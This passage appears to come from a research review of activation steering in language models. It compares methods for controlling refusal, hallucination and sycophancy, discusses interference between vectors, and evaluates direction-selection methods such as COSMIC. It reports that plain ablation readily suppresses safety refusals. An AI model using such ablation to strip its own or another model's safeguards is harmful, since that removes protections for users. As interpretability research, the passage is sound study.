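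Refusal was the easiest behaviour to change, but only with plain ablation and affine concept editing (ACE). The hardest was hallucination on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Plain ablation had the largest intended effects overall and the largest side effects, while ACE had smaller effects of both kinds. The methods differ in how they apply a direction as well as how they extract it, so these results don't isolate the effect of extraction.

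Steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the target behaviour often reduced side effects with little loss of effectiveness. This works best when the behaviour depends on the kind of prompt, as refusal does. Sycophancy can occur in almost any conversation, so deciding when to steer may be harder.

Vectors can also interfere with one another. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs of vectors for 19 general traits. For some pairs of steerable traits, both scores fell more than 20 points below what each vector achieved alone. This never happened when a pair included a trait that the model showed by default. The researchers added both vectors at full strength, so some of the failures may have come from pushing the activations too far.

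### Why refusal is unusually easy

Refusal is easy to label because public collections contain thousands of harmful and harmless requests, and people can usually agree on whether a model answered. For hallucination, researchers first have to check each answer against the facts. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests also start at opposite extremes, which leaves plenty of room for an intervention to show an effect.

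Many refusals also begin with the same few words, so researchers can estimate a vector's effect without generating full replies. But in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, easily recognised surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for more abstract concepts. Unlike a refusal, which may need only the right opening, writing in capitals has to continue throughout a reply.

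Strong training probably matters too. Safety training rewards a model for making the same decision across many kinds of harmful request, which could give later layers a consistent signal to use. This would help explain why Wang and colleagues found safety refusals much easier to control than refusals the model had only been instructed to give, a difference that the opening phrase alone can't easily explain. No experiment here varied the labels, the wording and the training separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

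Refusal is not always easy to control either. In *SteeringControl*'s later tests of plain ablation on Gemma-2-2B, every candidate direction exceeded the limit on side effects.

### Behaviours without an opening phrase

A selection method that needs no word list would be most useful for behaviours such as sycophancy, because a sycophantic reply can begin with almost any word. Researchers now usually generate full replies at many layers and strengths and have a judge score them. Zeng and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10 hours of GPU time per trait. COSMIC could in principle replace the judge. Someone would still have to write an instruction to be sycophantic, and COSMIC would then choose the vector that makes activations on ordinary prompts most resemble those under that instruction.

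COSMIC has not been shown to work for behaviours other than refusal, the only one tested in the COSMIC paper. Siu and colleagues later included COSMIC as an option in *SteeringControl*, but they did not use it in their experiments. COSMIC also measures activations at the first token of the reply, where those for a sycophantic answer may not differ from those for any other answer. The finding that the first two tokens help predict whether steering will succeed is mildly encouraging, although that prediction relied on labelled outcomes.

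There is better evidence that researchers can sometimes do without examples of the target behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reused vectors for general critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy. The best of these had 68% of the effect of a dedicated sycophancy vector in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. Choosing a suitable strength for the vectors still required measuring sycophancy. AntiPaSTO, described earlier, also steers honesty without labelled answers, though imprecisely.
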